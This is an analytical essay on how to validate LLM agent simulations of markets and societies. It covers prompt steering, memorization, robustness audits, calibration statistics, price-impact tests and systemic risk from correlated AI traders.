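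A model that recognizes an experiment may still behave as it otherwise would, so *The PIMMUR Principles* also reran some of the simulations. One tested the theory that groups of three settle into balanced patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original, the prompt told agents who was friends with whom, and 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced. When agents had varied backgrounds and had to work out the relationships from conversation, only 34.4% did. Some agents in the original setup cited the theory by name in their reasoning, which is good evidence that recognition played a part. But the drop may also reflect the loss of information in the new design, since an agent that doesn't know two others are enemies has no reason to choose between them.

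Recognizing an experiment can move an LLM's results closer to human behavior or further from it. For example, an LLM that recognizes the forecasting market of Saxena and colleagues could imitate the human bubbles or forecast the textbook value.

### What the prompt puts in

Prompts can also contain the result. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, six LLMs classified about half of the prompts as steering agents more than necessary. This estimate is rough because the share of prompts flagged ranged from 27% to 72% across the LLMs, and they often flagged personality traits that human experts considered legitimate.

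Removing a single instruction shows its effect more clearly. In a simulation of fake news, the prompt said that people often show confirmation bias and "you should demonstrate a similar tendency". With this instruction, 56% of agents came to believe the news, compared with 33% when it was removed. The instruction therefore accounts for a large part of the result, but not all of it.

A trait in the prompt does not always have an effect. In the trading experiment described earlier, which gave each of four traits to half the agents, only loss aversion worked in all four LLMs. A researcher therefore has to test each trait by removing it.

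Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Shifting Power*, found an extreme case in TRIBE, their simulation of the Australian government bond market, in which dealers trade with clients one at a time. When a client is available, GPT-4o-mini receives the client's bond and cash holdings and answers whether to trade now. A random draw then determines whether the client buys or sells. They compared two prompts with a version without an LLM, in which clients were available 20% of the time.

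| Version | Average lifespan of agents (maximum 1,500 steps) | Client assets traded |
|---|---|---|
| No LLM | 1,136 steps | 90% |
| LLM, prompt with slight aversion to trading | 27 steps | 0% |
| LLM, prompt about timeliness | 365 steps | 7% |

A slight aversion in the prompt stopped all trading. With the other prompt, clients were available 22.8% of the time, about as often as without the LLM, but agents survived only a third as long.

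Vidler and Walsh blame clusters of refusals, which leave dealers with nobody to trade with. They report that the share of "yes" answers averaged 57% and ranged from 0% to 100% in groups of ten. But if each answer were an independent draw with a 57% chance of "yes", about one group in 4,600 would be all refusals. In a long simulation, the range alone is therefore weak evidence of clustering, and the frequency of all-refusal groups would be better evidence.

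The conference abstract doesn't give the wording of the prompts or any data on how often real clients refuse to trade. Without such data, a modeller could make the simulated market active or inactive by rewording a sentence in the prompt.

TwinMarket bases its personas on real transactions, so the habit of selling winners is a reasonable input. But when the agents then sell winners, that behavior can't also count as a finding.

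### Many versions of one simulation

Even without a suggestive prompt, a simulation can match a regularity by luck. A researcher has to choose the model, its temperature (how random its answers are), the wording, the agents' memory and the number of agents, and can try many combinations. If each version of the simulation has a 5% chance of a lucky match, a researcher who tries 20 independent versions has a 64% chance of at least one.

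Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how much such choices matter. In their first case, two copies of an LLM play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players earn 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other nothing. Ye and colleagues prompted the players to be strategic and maximize their payoff, and wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table.

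GPT-5.2 players cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The same change shifted cooperation by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek. A team that tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format hardly matters.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye et al., 2026) extended the experiment. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions of each element of the prompt, which may be why DeepSeek's figure for the persona is higher than in the first paper. For the switch from a paragraph to a bullet list, the last column compares the effect when the LLM plays a copy of itself with the average effect when it plays four simple programs.

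| Model | Persona format | Description of the game | Format of past moves | Extra effect when playing a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 | +48.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | +46.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 | +28.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 | −8.8 |

Interaction made three of the four models more sensitive to the prompt. One likely reason is that players retaliate. If a bullet list makes a player defect once, its opponent may defect in return, and the difference grows. Testing a prompt on a single agent can therefore understate its effect on a simulated society.

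In the second case, 100 agents with fixed opinions discuss AI regulation on a social network. A modest increase in the number of links between like-minded agents raised the share of interactions within the same camp from 46% to 54%. The result should depend on these links, because they are a real feature of the society being modelled. The format of the persona should not matter, but in the follow-up it changed how strongly GPT-5.2 agents sorted themselves by opinion, while it had little effect on Claude Haiku agents.

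Audits evidently need replication too, because the follow-up did not fully replicate the first paper's results. In the first paper, GPT-5.2 agents sorted themselves more strongly when they saw more posts, and how often they were active made no significant difference. In the follow-up, activity had an effect but the number of posts did not. Differences in the setup or the statistical tests may explain this.

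Ye and colleagues propose that the amount of testing should depend on the claim. A simulation used only to suggest hypotheses needs a few checks, one used to explain a mechanism needs more, and one used to guide policy needs the most. They point out that other fields have standard ways to test how sensitive results are to the researcher's choices, in response to the objection that all research has this sensitivity.

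Passing an audit would still not show that the agents behave like people. If a market's price rule produces fat tails, they would appear whatever the model or prompt, so an audit also needs a baseline that keeps the price rule but removes the agents' behaviour.

### What changes with newer models

Most published simulations used models that have since been replaced, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and their results often change with the model. The limit on how many agents can agree disappeared with the newest reasoning models. EconAgent's economy behaved differently with each LLM, and also when Itkin changed the prompt's wording or added reasoning. Earlier experiments, several of them on older models, suggested that LLMs would calm markets, but Saxena and colleagues found that some newer models formed bubbles. They report, however, that their results held when they varied the temperature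 and the agents' memory.

Newer models are also more prone to leakage. Jia found that a date in the prompt triggered hindsight in none of the three 2024 models where the test worked, in four of five from 2025 and in all six from 2026. Newer models may also recognize experiments more often. *The PIMMUR Principles* found a recognition rate of 50.8% in an earlier pilot with older LLMs, although the pilot covered only 39 papers. A newer model may therefore predict households better but be worse at playing someone who doesn't know what happened next.

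A model's name does not fully identify it. Ren and colleagues point out that vendors update the models they host. Jia ran one open model at two numerical precisions, and the estimated effect of the date fell from 19.3 to 5.6 percentage points, although the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap.

### When learned habits are an advantage

The case for LLM agents depends on the same training data that makes memorization possible. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that memorization is not bad in itself. A student who only memorizes the answers to a game theory exam fails when the payoffs change, but one who understands the material can handle a new game. If LLMs are like the second student, their training on a large amount of text about human behaviour is the reason to use them.

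This defence holds when the behaviour carries over to situations that the model cannot have read about. The household surveys described earlier are encouraging, since the LLMs predicted answers given after their training about as well as older ones. The defence fails when irrelevant details change the behaviour, as the bullet list did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or when the training data include the outcome being tested. Someone simulating a stock market could check by changing the dividend, the trading rules and the asset names, then comparing the agents with people trading in the same new market.

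Simulated AI trading agents should know financial history, because deployed ones will. But deployed agents won't know future prices, so a simulation set in a period whose prices the model has memorized misrepresents them as well.

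## Which tests are stronger than matching stylized facts?

Matching stylized facts is weak evidence if simpler models match them too, even when nothing leaks from the training data or the prompt. Few studies of LLM agents use stronger tests.

### How researchers validate LLM simulations now

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 simulations in which LLM agents interact and are supposed to behave like people. An earlier version of the review appeared as *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*

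In 22 of the 35 studies, the main evidence was subjective. In some, people or another LLM judged whether the agents seemed believable. Others relied on an argument that the outcome resembled a known social pattern, without measuring how closely. Fifteen studies had only subjective evidence, and about half of the 35 made some objective comparison with outside data. One person classified all the studies, so the counts are approximate. Under this classification, TwinMarket's plots of stylized facts would probably count as subjective evidence.

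Most of the studies also relied on a single run, and cost is one reason. Larooij and Törnberg consider 100 agents who each interact 10 times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 LLM calls. At prices from June 2025, one run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, would take 1,000 runs and cost $5,000 or $100,000. (The paper gives half a million dollars for the second figure, which seems to be a slip.)

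Larooij and Törnberg say a validation should test the outcome or mechanism that the simulation is meant to explain, use human data or preregistered experiments, and cover several runs. Showing that agents' posts sound natural, for instance, does little to validate a simulation of how a social media feed changes what people share.

The table lists six tests, roughly in order of how much they can rule out.

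| Test | What a pass helps to rule out | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Targets fixed in advance | The researcher kept only the measures that matched | A simpler model may match as well |
| Several patterns at different levels | A mechanism that produces only some of them | The sizes may be far off |
| Quantitative distance | The right pattern with the wrong size | The modeller may have tuned the model to fit |
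| Facts held out from calibration | A match that comes from tuning | Unrealistic agents may produce realistic totals |
| Individual decisions compared with data | Errors that cancel out in the totals | Interactions or trading rules may be unrealistic |
| Response to an intervention | A model that fits the past but reacts wrongly | Other interventions may have different effects |

### Choosing several patterns in advance

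Suppose a bad model has a 30% chance of matching each of 16 independent statistics. It will match at least four of them 75% of the time, and a researcher can then report those four. If the researcher names four statistics before the first run, the model has less than a 1% chance of matching all four.

Stylized facts are not independent, so matching four of them can be much weaker evidence than passing four independent tests. A stronger test is to match patterns at different levels, such as individual orders, the order book and returns, because many mechanisms can produce any one pattern but far fewer can produce them all. Ecologists call this strategy pattern-oriented modelling.

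*Get Real* (Vyetrenko, Byrd and colleagues, 2019) collects realism metrics for simulated order books that can serve this purpose. Besides Cont's facts about returns, the list includes order sizes, the time until traders cancel orders, the volume waiting at the best price, and the daily pattern of trading, which is heaviest near the open and close.

They compared data on US stocks with two simulated markets of 100 traders each. In the first, all the traders placed orders without looking at the order book, although each had a noisy estimate of the stock's value. The second had 50 of these traders plus trend-followers, a market maker and traders who learned from recent orders which prices were likely to be accepted.

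Returns in both markets had fat tails, and the mixed market's returns were closer to the real ones. But neither market reproduced the absence of autocorrelation in returns or the real link between volume and volatility. In the mixed market, trading was lightest at the open and close, the reverse of the real pattern.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, recommend a similar approach for social simulations, with separate checks of the environment, individual decisions, interactions and aggregate outcomes. They warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous environment makes unvalidated agents seem credible. A market simulation with an exchange's exact matching rules carries the same risk, because a realistic order book is not evidence that the LLMs trading in it behave realistically.

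### Measuring how far off a simulation is

A simulation can show the right pattern at the wrong size. The method of simulated moments, which *A new structural stochastic volatility model of asset pricing* (2016) describes as one of the most prominent ways to estimate such models, measures the error. A moment here is any summary statistic, such as kurtosis. If $d$ is the list of differences between the simulated and real moments, the distance is

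$$J=d'Wd.$$

The matrix $W$ sets the weights. It is usually the inverse of the covariance matrix of the real moments, so that an imprecise moment counts for less.

Suppose the real excess kurtosis is 8, with a standard error of 2, and the simulated value is 5. The real autocorrelation of absolute returns is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.03, and the simulated value is 0.10. If the errors are independent,

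$$J=\frac{(5-8)^2}{2^2}+\frac{(0.10-0.20)^2}{0.03^2}=2.25+11.11\approx 13.4.$$

If the model were correct, $J$ would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time and 13.4 about 0.1% of the time. The simulation clearly fails this test, although it would pass a yes-or-no check because it has both fat tails and volatility clustering. Nearly all of the distance comes from the clustering. The kurtosis alone would pass, since 2.25 is below the single-moment threshold of 3.84.

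The calculation treats the simulated moments as exact. If they came from one run as long as the real series, they would have sampling errors too. If those errors were as large as the real series' errors, $J$ would halve to 6.7, and the simulation would still fail the test.

$J$ also depends on the correlation between the two errors. With a correlation of 0.5, $J$ is 11.1, because a real sample with unusually high kurtosis would then tend to have unusually high clustering too. With a correlation of −0.5, it is 24.5. *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading* (2016) estimated the full matrix for five moments, including kurtosis, but used only three days of trading in Anglo American shares, so the weights are uncertain.

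Some studies instead check whether the confidence intervals of the real and simulated moments overlap, which makes it easier for a noisy simulation to pass. Dicks and Gebbie called their calibration a partial success because some intervals overlapped, but acknowledged that the overlap in the GARCH estimates could be due to the high variance of the simulated ones. In *Simulation and estimation of an agent-based market-model with a matching engine* (2021), a 95% interval for kurtosis contains the comparison value of 4.12, but it runs from about −1,195 to 5,842 and would contain almost any other value too.

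For returns with very fat tails, the tail index would be a better target for $J$ than the unreliable sample kurtosis.

Researchers can also compare whole distributions. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) does this for order-book data such as the bid-ask spread and the time between messages. One of its measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between two histograms. If the spread is one tick (the smallest price step) 60% of the time in reality and 50% in a simulation, and two ticks otherwise, the distance is 0.10. *LOB-Bench* also compares conditional distributions, such as the spread at a given time of day, which can reveal errors that cancel out over the whole day. The models tested drifted further from the real data the longer they ran, so a short test can overstate how realistic a simulation is.

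### Are exact values fair targets?

Mizuta (2022), in *Do new investment strategies take existing strategies' returns*, argues that matching exact values is not a stronger test than matching stylized facts. Across assets and periods, kurtosis ranges from about 1 to 100 and the autocorrelation of squared returns from about 0 to 0.2, so a model should produce values that are significantly positive and within a reasonable range. Tuning it to one asset's exact values would risk overfitting and make the model too complex to understand.

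This suits Mizuta's question of whether traders who bet on short-term reversals take profits from trend-followers. In the simulation, a trend-follower earned 105% when a reversal trader was present and 90% otherwise, so the two seem to help each other. Exact kurtosis matters little here because the finding concerns the direction of an effect in a generic market.

The objection is weaker when a simulation claims to represent a particular market. A match is also limited evidence, because a range from 1 to 100 excludes very few models with fat tails.

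The distance $J$ can take the variation into account. Suppose that across comparable markets, kurtosis has a standard deviation of 10 and the autocorrelation of absolute returns has one of 0.06. If $W$ uses these figures in place of the standard errors, the same simulation has

$$J=\left(\frac{3}{10}\right)^2+\left(\frac{0.10}{0.06}\right)^2\approx 2.9,$$

and it passes. It could be one of these markets, even though it is a bad model of the specific market with a kurtosis of 8 and an autocorrelation of 0.20. Researchers should state which of the two they are simulating before they run the test.

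### Facts left out of the fit

A small $J$ is weak evidence for a model if the modeller chose the parameters to make it small. With two adjustable parameters and two moments, a flexible model can often bring $J$ close to zero. Each fitted parameter therefore lowers the rejection threshold, and a fit with as many parameters as moments does not test the model.

Beikirch and colleagues report that Franke and Westerhoff fitted their market model to financial data using the method of simulated moments. To test the fitted model, a researcher would need another statistic, another asset or a later period.

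Researchers who calibrate a simulation by editing prompts don't count the parameters, so they don't know how far to lower the threshold. A team that has tuned its personas to reproduce volatility clustering could still test the link between volume and volatility, as long as it didn't look at that link while editing them.

### Comparing individual decisions with data

Tests of individual decisions, such as the household surveys and the herding experiment described earlier, can detect errors that cancel out in the totals. They should check how much people differ as well as what the average person does.

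*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 simulations. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked how much the agents' behaviour varied, and most of those found less variation than among people. In one number-guessing game, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as human players (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than they did.

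Too little variation among agents can change a simulation's outcome. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with models in which people act once enough others have acted. Suppose 100 investors each sell after a certain number of others have sold, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first investor sells, which triggers the second, and eventually everyone sells. If LLM agents stand in for these investors and all have a threshold of about 50, nobody sells and there is no crash, even though the average threshold is right.

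### Replicating known experiments, then predicting new ones

Cross, Haber and Yamins propose a two-stage protocol in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*. The researcher first builds the simplest agent that reproduces the results of known experiments, adding components only when a simpler version fails. The researcher then uses this agent to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run, and can test the prediction by running the experiment with people.

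In the first experiment, a bystander could pay to punish someone who refused to share money. Without personas, the GPT-4o agents punished every time, while people varied. Personas created variation, but unlike people, the agents still did not trust punishers more than non-punishers. When a further prompt asked the agents to consider what others were thinking, they sent punishers 22% more money than non-punishers.

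The second experiment was a game in which four players contribute to a shared fund. In some versions, players can warn others about selfish partners, and in some of these they can also vote to exclude them. Cross and colleagues listed six effects found in people. The agent from the first experiment reproduced three of them. With an added prompt about maximizing long-term earnings, it reproduced five. A prompt about emotions did not help.

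The improvement from three to five is calibration, because the prompts were added in response to the failures. The real test is the second stage, in which the agents predicted that a discussion before each round would raise a group's average contribution from 35.8 to 38.2 points out of 40. They also predicted that the share of bystanders who punish would fall from 65% to 49% if nobody could find out who had punished.

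Cross and colleagues have not yet tested either prediction on people. The punishment result is also less novel than it seems. Earlier studies had found that people behave more generously when others are watching, and GPT-4o's training data may include accounts of those studies, so the size of the drop is a better test than its direction.

The same protocol would work for traders. A team could tune agents on Cipriani and Guarino's herding experiment, publish the agents' predictions for the ambiguous-news version suggested earlier, and then run that version with people.

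### What happens after a large order

A simulation used to test trading strategies or policies has to react realistically to events that are not in the data. For a market, the simplest test of this is to submit a large order.

Vyetrenko and colleagues include price impact in their list, but they measure it from ordinary trading, as the average price move in intervals when buying outweighs selling by a given amount. Cause and effect are hard to separate in such data, because a rising price can also attract buyers. In a simulation, the researcher can insert an order and compare the outcome with a run without it.

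Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, did this with five neural networks that generate order-book messages one after another, much as an LLM generates text. These are not LLM agents, but the same test would work for LLM agents that trade through an order book. The target is a regularity called the square-root law:

$$I=\sigma\,Y\left(\frac{Q}{V}\right)^{0.5}.$$

Here $I$ is the price move, $\sigma$ is daily volatility, $Q$ is the size of the order, $V$ is the day's trading volume, and $Y$ is about 0.5 in real markets. If daily volatility is 2%, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by about 0.1%. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far.

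The test works as follows:

1. The simulator runs freely, and the researchers compare its order flow and price movements with those of the real stock.
2. They insert 100 small buy orders, which make up about 10% of all market orders during that time. They repeat this with sell orders and take half the difference between the two price moves, which cancels any drift that has nothing to do with the orders.
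3. They repeat the run but hide the inserted orders from the model. Any remaining impact is mechanical and comes from using up the orders waiting in the book.
4. In another run, they stop after ten orders and watch whether the price comes back. After a real large order, about two-thirds of the move remains after one or two times the order's duration, and about half after ten times.

Nigmatulin and colleagues fixed the orders, the statistical method and the pass marks before testing any model. They also tried their method on 500 data sets that contained no impact, and it never detected one.

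A replay of real data necessarily passed the first step, but its later prices did not respond to the inserted orders. A replay therefore cannot be used to test a strategy that moves the price, even though it is perfectly realistic by the usual statistics.

The five neural models did respond to the orders. In all 25 combinations of model and stock, the impact was at least three times as large when the model could see the orders as when it could not. But the models responded too strongly. The exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, and every confidence interval excluded 0.5. For AMD shares, the highest exponent was 0.93, so an order four times as large moved the price 3.6 times as far, and the value of $Y$ was 4 to 17 times the real one.

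No model showed the price credibly returning after the orders stopped. The pass mark is strict. On AMD, passing required keeping 81% or less of the peak impact, and even a baseline with fading impact written into it kept 89%. But in four of the five neural models, the price kept moving in the same direction, and the impact ended above its peak.

Simulators with more realistic statistics did not reliably respond more realistically. Nigmatulin and colleagues ranked the simulators by their *LOB-Bench* distance score and by how close their exponent was to 0.5. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.54 for Alphabet's shares and −0.71 for Microsoft's, so distance scores can't replace an intervention test.

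A simulator can also pass an intervention test because its designers built in the response. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, built a simulator with a feedback rule that adds up recent buying and selling and lets its influence fade slowly. The simulator reproduces both the shape of the price impact and its partial reversal. This is useful for testing trading strategies, but it doesn't explain why traders respond as they do. In a market of LLM agents, a realistic response would be evidence that the agents behave realistically only if it came from their orders and disappeared when those orders were replaced with random ones.

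### Changes of rules, and the Lucas critique

Policy questions usually involve changes such as a new tax, a trading halt or a new kind of trader, which are larger than a single order. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may break down under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. The standard example is the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. If a central bank tries to lower unemployment by allowing more inflation, people come to expect the inflation, and unemployment may not stay lower.

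The Lucas critique applies to any simulation fitted to past data, however well it fits. Suppose one model produces volatility clustering through herding and another through slow changes in the order book. Both could have the same $J$, but a rule that hides other traders' orders might calm the first market and leave the second unchanged. *Simulation and estimation of an agent-based market-model with a matching engine* makes the related point that if several sets of parameters fit equally well, we can't assume a change in the model reflects the same change in the market.

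LLM agents may have an advantage here because they can read about a new tax and trade differently, while a trader with fixed rules can't respond unless the programmer writes a response. But the LLM's response could still be wrong. On questions about policies and shocks, the small household model that Huang and colleagues trained did worse than a forecast of no change, which is the kind of failure Lucas warned about.

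The best test is to predict the effects of a real rule change before looking at the data. Vyetrenko and colleagues describe a simulation that Nasdaq's researchers used to study a smaller tick size. The bid-ask spread widened with some mixes of traders, although smaller ticks would be expected to narrow it. Because the result depends on which traders are in the market, the simulation alone isn't enough to decide what a real exchange should do.

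From 2016 to 2018, a US pilot programme raised the tick size from one cent to five for the shares of randomly chosen smaller companies. A team could calibrate LLM traders on data from before the pilot, change only the tick size, and compare the predicted changes in spreads and trading volume with the real ones. The pilot's results may be in the LLMs' training data, so the team should also test a tick size that no exchange has used and check whether the agents' response still makes sense.

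For many policies, no comparable change has happened yet. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate how AI developers, regulators and investors respond to different designs of AI benchmarks. They run the simulation both with LLMs and with fixed rules, and present the results as hypotheses, not predictions. Taillandier and colleagues accept LLM simulations for exploring ideas if the patterns persist across new random seeds, reworded prompts and a change of model. For simulations used to explain causes, they say the LLM should also add something that a simple rule does not. They think current methods cannot support precise forecasts of a policy's effects.

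A new kind of participant raises the same problem as a new rule. Price impact measured when people and conventional programs placed most orders may not hold once LLM agents place many of them, because the agents may withdraw their orders at different times. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* proposes comparing simulated markets with historical periods of stress, which would test the simulation against how past traders behaved. To test LLM traders, researchers would need to run the deployed models through the same shocks and measure how quickly they withdraw their orders.

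## When can a simulation tell us about systemic risk from AI traders?

Systemic risk is the danger that trouble in one place spreads until a large part of the financial system stops working. AI traders could add to it if many of them sold at the same time. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the supply of orders that others can trade against.

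Stylized facts describe past markets, but this question concerns a market that doesn't exist yet, in which AI agents place many of the orders. The agents in such a simulation don't have to resemble people, so it would not count against them if they herded less than finance professionals, as Hansen and Lee's LLMs did.

Other parts of the simulation have to be right instead:

- the price mechanism, above all how far an order moves the price;
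- how much money traders have borrowed, and how fast liquidity disappears in a panic;
- the AI models that firms deploy, and the instructions they give them;
- the share of trading that each model controls;
- the news, data and risk software that the agents have in common.

### Why price impact and borrowing matter so much

A crash feeds on itself. Suppose that each 1% fall in price makes some traders sell, and that their selling pushes the price down by another $\kappa$%. The second fall causes more selling, and so on, so the total fall in per cent is

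$$1+\kappa+\kappa^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\kappa}.$$

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) derives this formula for a market where price impact is proportional to order size. The total is 2% if $\kappa$ is 0.5, 5% if it is 0.8 and 20% if it is 0.95. A simulation that puts $\kappa$ at 0.8 when the true value is 0.95 therefore underestimates the crash by a factor of four. Since $\kappa$ combines the traders' reaction with the price impact, even a perfect copy of the deployed agents would give the wrong answer if the simulated market had the wrong price impact.

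Borrowing raises $\kappa$. For example, a fund might own $100 of bonds, $80 of it bought with borrowed money, and have to keep its holdings at five times its own capital. If prices fall by 5%, the bonds are worth $95 and the fund's capital is $15. It can now hold only $75 of bonds, so it has to sell $20 worth, about a fifth of what it has left, whereas a fund without debt would not have to sell any.

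The lender's limit forces this sale, whatever the fund manager thinks, so replacing the manager with an LLM might change little. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that in many government bond markets, hedge funds borrow relatively heavily and follow similar strategies. It adds that, according to market contacts, sales by such funds contributed to a recent rise in French bond yields. Neither of the two simulations described below models borrowing, so both leave out sales forced by lenders' limits.

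### What past regularities can still test

Before adding AI agents, researchers can run the simulation with only conventional traders and compare its stylized facts with those in today's market data. A match would prove little, but a failure would be a reason to fix the price mechanism before going further. Finding that prices respond to large orders according to the square-root law would be better evidence, because it tests price impact directly.

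It is harder to say whether a simulation should still match the stylized facts once AI traders are added. The argument for requiring a match is that most of the facts survived the earlier shift from human to automated trading. This argument is strongest for the absence of autocorrelation in returns. If a simulated market with a few AI traders has predictable prices, the simulation is probably missing something, because in a real market somebody would trade on the pattern until it disappeared. Other facts are not enforced by trading in this way. A market of AI traders might really have thinner tails on most days. If so, a modeller who adjusted the agents until the old tails came back would be removing a real result.

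Because these facts are so persistent, they give little warning of a crash. US share prices had fat tails and volatility clustering long before the Flash Crash of 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within an afternoon, and they have had both since. Nobody could have predicted from those facts that automated traders would stop supplying liquidity that day.

### Do the agents' errors cancel out?

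A large number of AI traders would be harmless if their mistakes were unrelated. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the mistakes are related, and it studies correlated behaviour rather than herding.

They divide each agent's order into two parts. If the price is $100 and the asset is worth $120, one part responds to the $20 gap and moves the price towards the true value. The remainder covers everything else that the agent reacts to, such as the recent trend, the news or its own portfolio. Let this remainder have variance $\sigma^2$ for each of $N$ agents, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between two agents. The variance of the average then contains $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, all divided by $N^2$, which simplifies to

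$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar r)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second does not depend on $N$, so adding agents cannot bring the total below the second term.

Ross and colleagues estimate that the variance of a single agent's order, $\sigma^2$, is 0.021 and that the variance of the average order levels off at 0.010 as agents are added, so the correlation between agents' orders, $\rho$, is about 0.48. With 1,000 agents, the variance of the average would fall to 0.00002 if their orders were independent, but with this correlation it falls only to 0.010, and even a million agents would not lower it noticeably. The standard deviation of the average order therefore remains about 70% of a single agent's, however many agents are added.

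The estimate comes from seven LLMs that each responded to 64 market situations, which differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers per model and situation, removed the part the gap explained, and correlated what was left.

Averaging five answers removes much of each model's randomness, but a deployed agent may trade on a single answer. Single orders would therefore vary more and correlate less, although the floor would not change, because independent randomness averages out across many agents. The remainder also includes sensible reactions. Two models that both buy slightly more when analysts are optimistic count as correlated, even if the analysts are right. The value of 0.48 therefore partly reflects how much the trends and analysts' views differed across the 64 situations, and it could change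 with other situations.

### Are better models more alike?

The seven models form 21 pairs. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. Ross and colleagues tried two measures of capability, and the relationship was statistically significant with both. The regressions explained 48% and 58% of the differences between pairs. The 21 pairs provide less information than 21 independent observations would, because each model belongs to six of them, so one unusual model could affect more than a quarter of the data.

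A higher correlation also doesn't necessarily mean more risk. The floor is $\rho\sigma^2$, and better models may have a smaller $\sigma^2$. If $\rho$ doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 while $\sigma^2$ fell from 0.03 to 0.01, the floor would drop from 0.009 to 0.006. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both terms, but they report one floor for all the models combined. The claim in their title requires a higher floor for better models, but their evidence covers only the correlation.

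They also found that two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies, and conclude that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failures. But the paper's appendix lists only eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include just three same-company pairs. With so little data, the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect.

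### A market with accurate and with false information

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value starts at $100, jumps to $120 after a third of the rounds and falls to $90 after two thirds. The agents see recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a noisy estimate of the true value. After each round, the price rises or falls in proportion to the average net order:

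$$P_t=P_{t-1}+\delta\,\frac{\text{net}_t}{N}.$$

The price followed the true value more closely as LLMs replaced traders who placed random orders. When all the traders were LLMs, the price differed from the true value by an average of $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The three models fall in the same order when ranked by how much they traded in response to a given gap between price and true value.

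The price rule makes this result easy to get. If agents buy $\lambda$ units for every dollar by which the asset is underpriced, each round multiplies the gap by $1-\delta\lambda$. With $\delta\lambda=0.5$, a gap of $20 shrinks to $10 and then to $5. A one-line program that buys when the price is below the estimated value and sells when it is above would do the same. Random traders are a low standard because they can't detect the change in value. But if $\delta\lambda$ were 2.1, every correction would overshoot and the gap would grow, from $20 to −$22 and then to about $24. The researchers choose $\delta$, so they influence whether the same agents stabilize or destabilize the market.

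In the last experiment, every agent read the same eight comments in each round. When the comments were generic and mixed, every order moved the price in the right direction. In the other version, all eight comments said the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. In markets with only LLM traders, the share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% with Gemini, 54% with Haiku and 42% with Sonnet. The average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline.

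The size of that error is puzzling. An agent that followed the comments exactly would price the asset 25% to 30% too low, an average error of $26 to $31. The paper's discussion gives the market of random traders as the baseline. A price that stayed at $100 would be off by $10 on average, and random trading should do no better, so following the comments would produce an error of at most about three times the baseline. Five to seven times the baseline would be $50 or more. Either the agents pushed the price far below the level the comments recommended, or the multiple refers to the market with neutral comments, which the paper also calls a baseline.

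Whichever it is, the experiment shows that these models will abandon a fairly accurate estimate when all the commentary in the prompt contradicts it, which is useful to know about agents that read news feeds. It is much weaker evidence of how often AI traders will make the same mistake at once, because the researchers supplied both the shared mistake and the instruction to act on it. A fairer test would use comments that disagreed with the estimate but gave no trading advice, or a mixture in which five of the eight comments were wrong.

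### How far to trust the simulated market

Ross and colleagues ran each setting five times with accurate information and three times in the experiment with comments. That is enough runs to detect a fall in accuracy from 100% to 54%, but too few to study rare disasters, which are the main concern with systemic risk. If a crash happens in one run out of ten, five runs would include no crash 59% of the time, and three runs would include none 73% of the time.

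The price rule leaves out liquidity crises. The market maker always quotes a 0.5% spread, and a given order imbalance moves the price as much in a panic as on a quiet day. In Lopez-Lira's market, by contrast, unfilled orders wait in an order book, so they can run out.

Some of the correlation in the simulated market also comes from its setup. All the agents start with the same portfolio, so they run out of cash or shares at about the same time. Ross and colleagues say this is the main thing that agents from different companies have in common in the simulation. Real funds hold different portfolios, so the simulation probably exaggerates this source of correlation.

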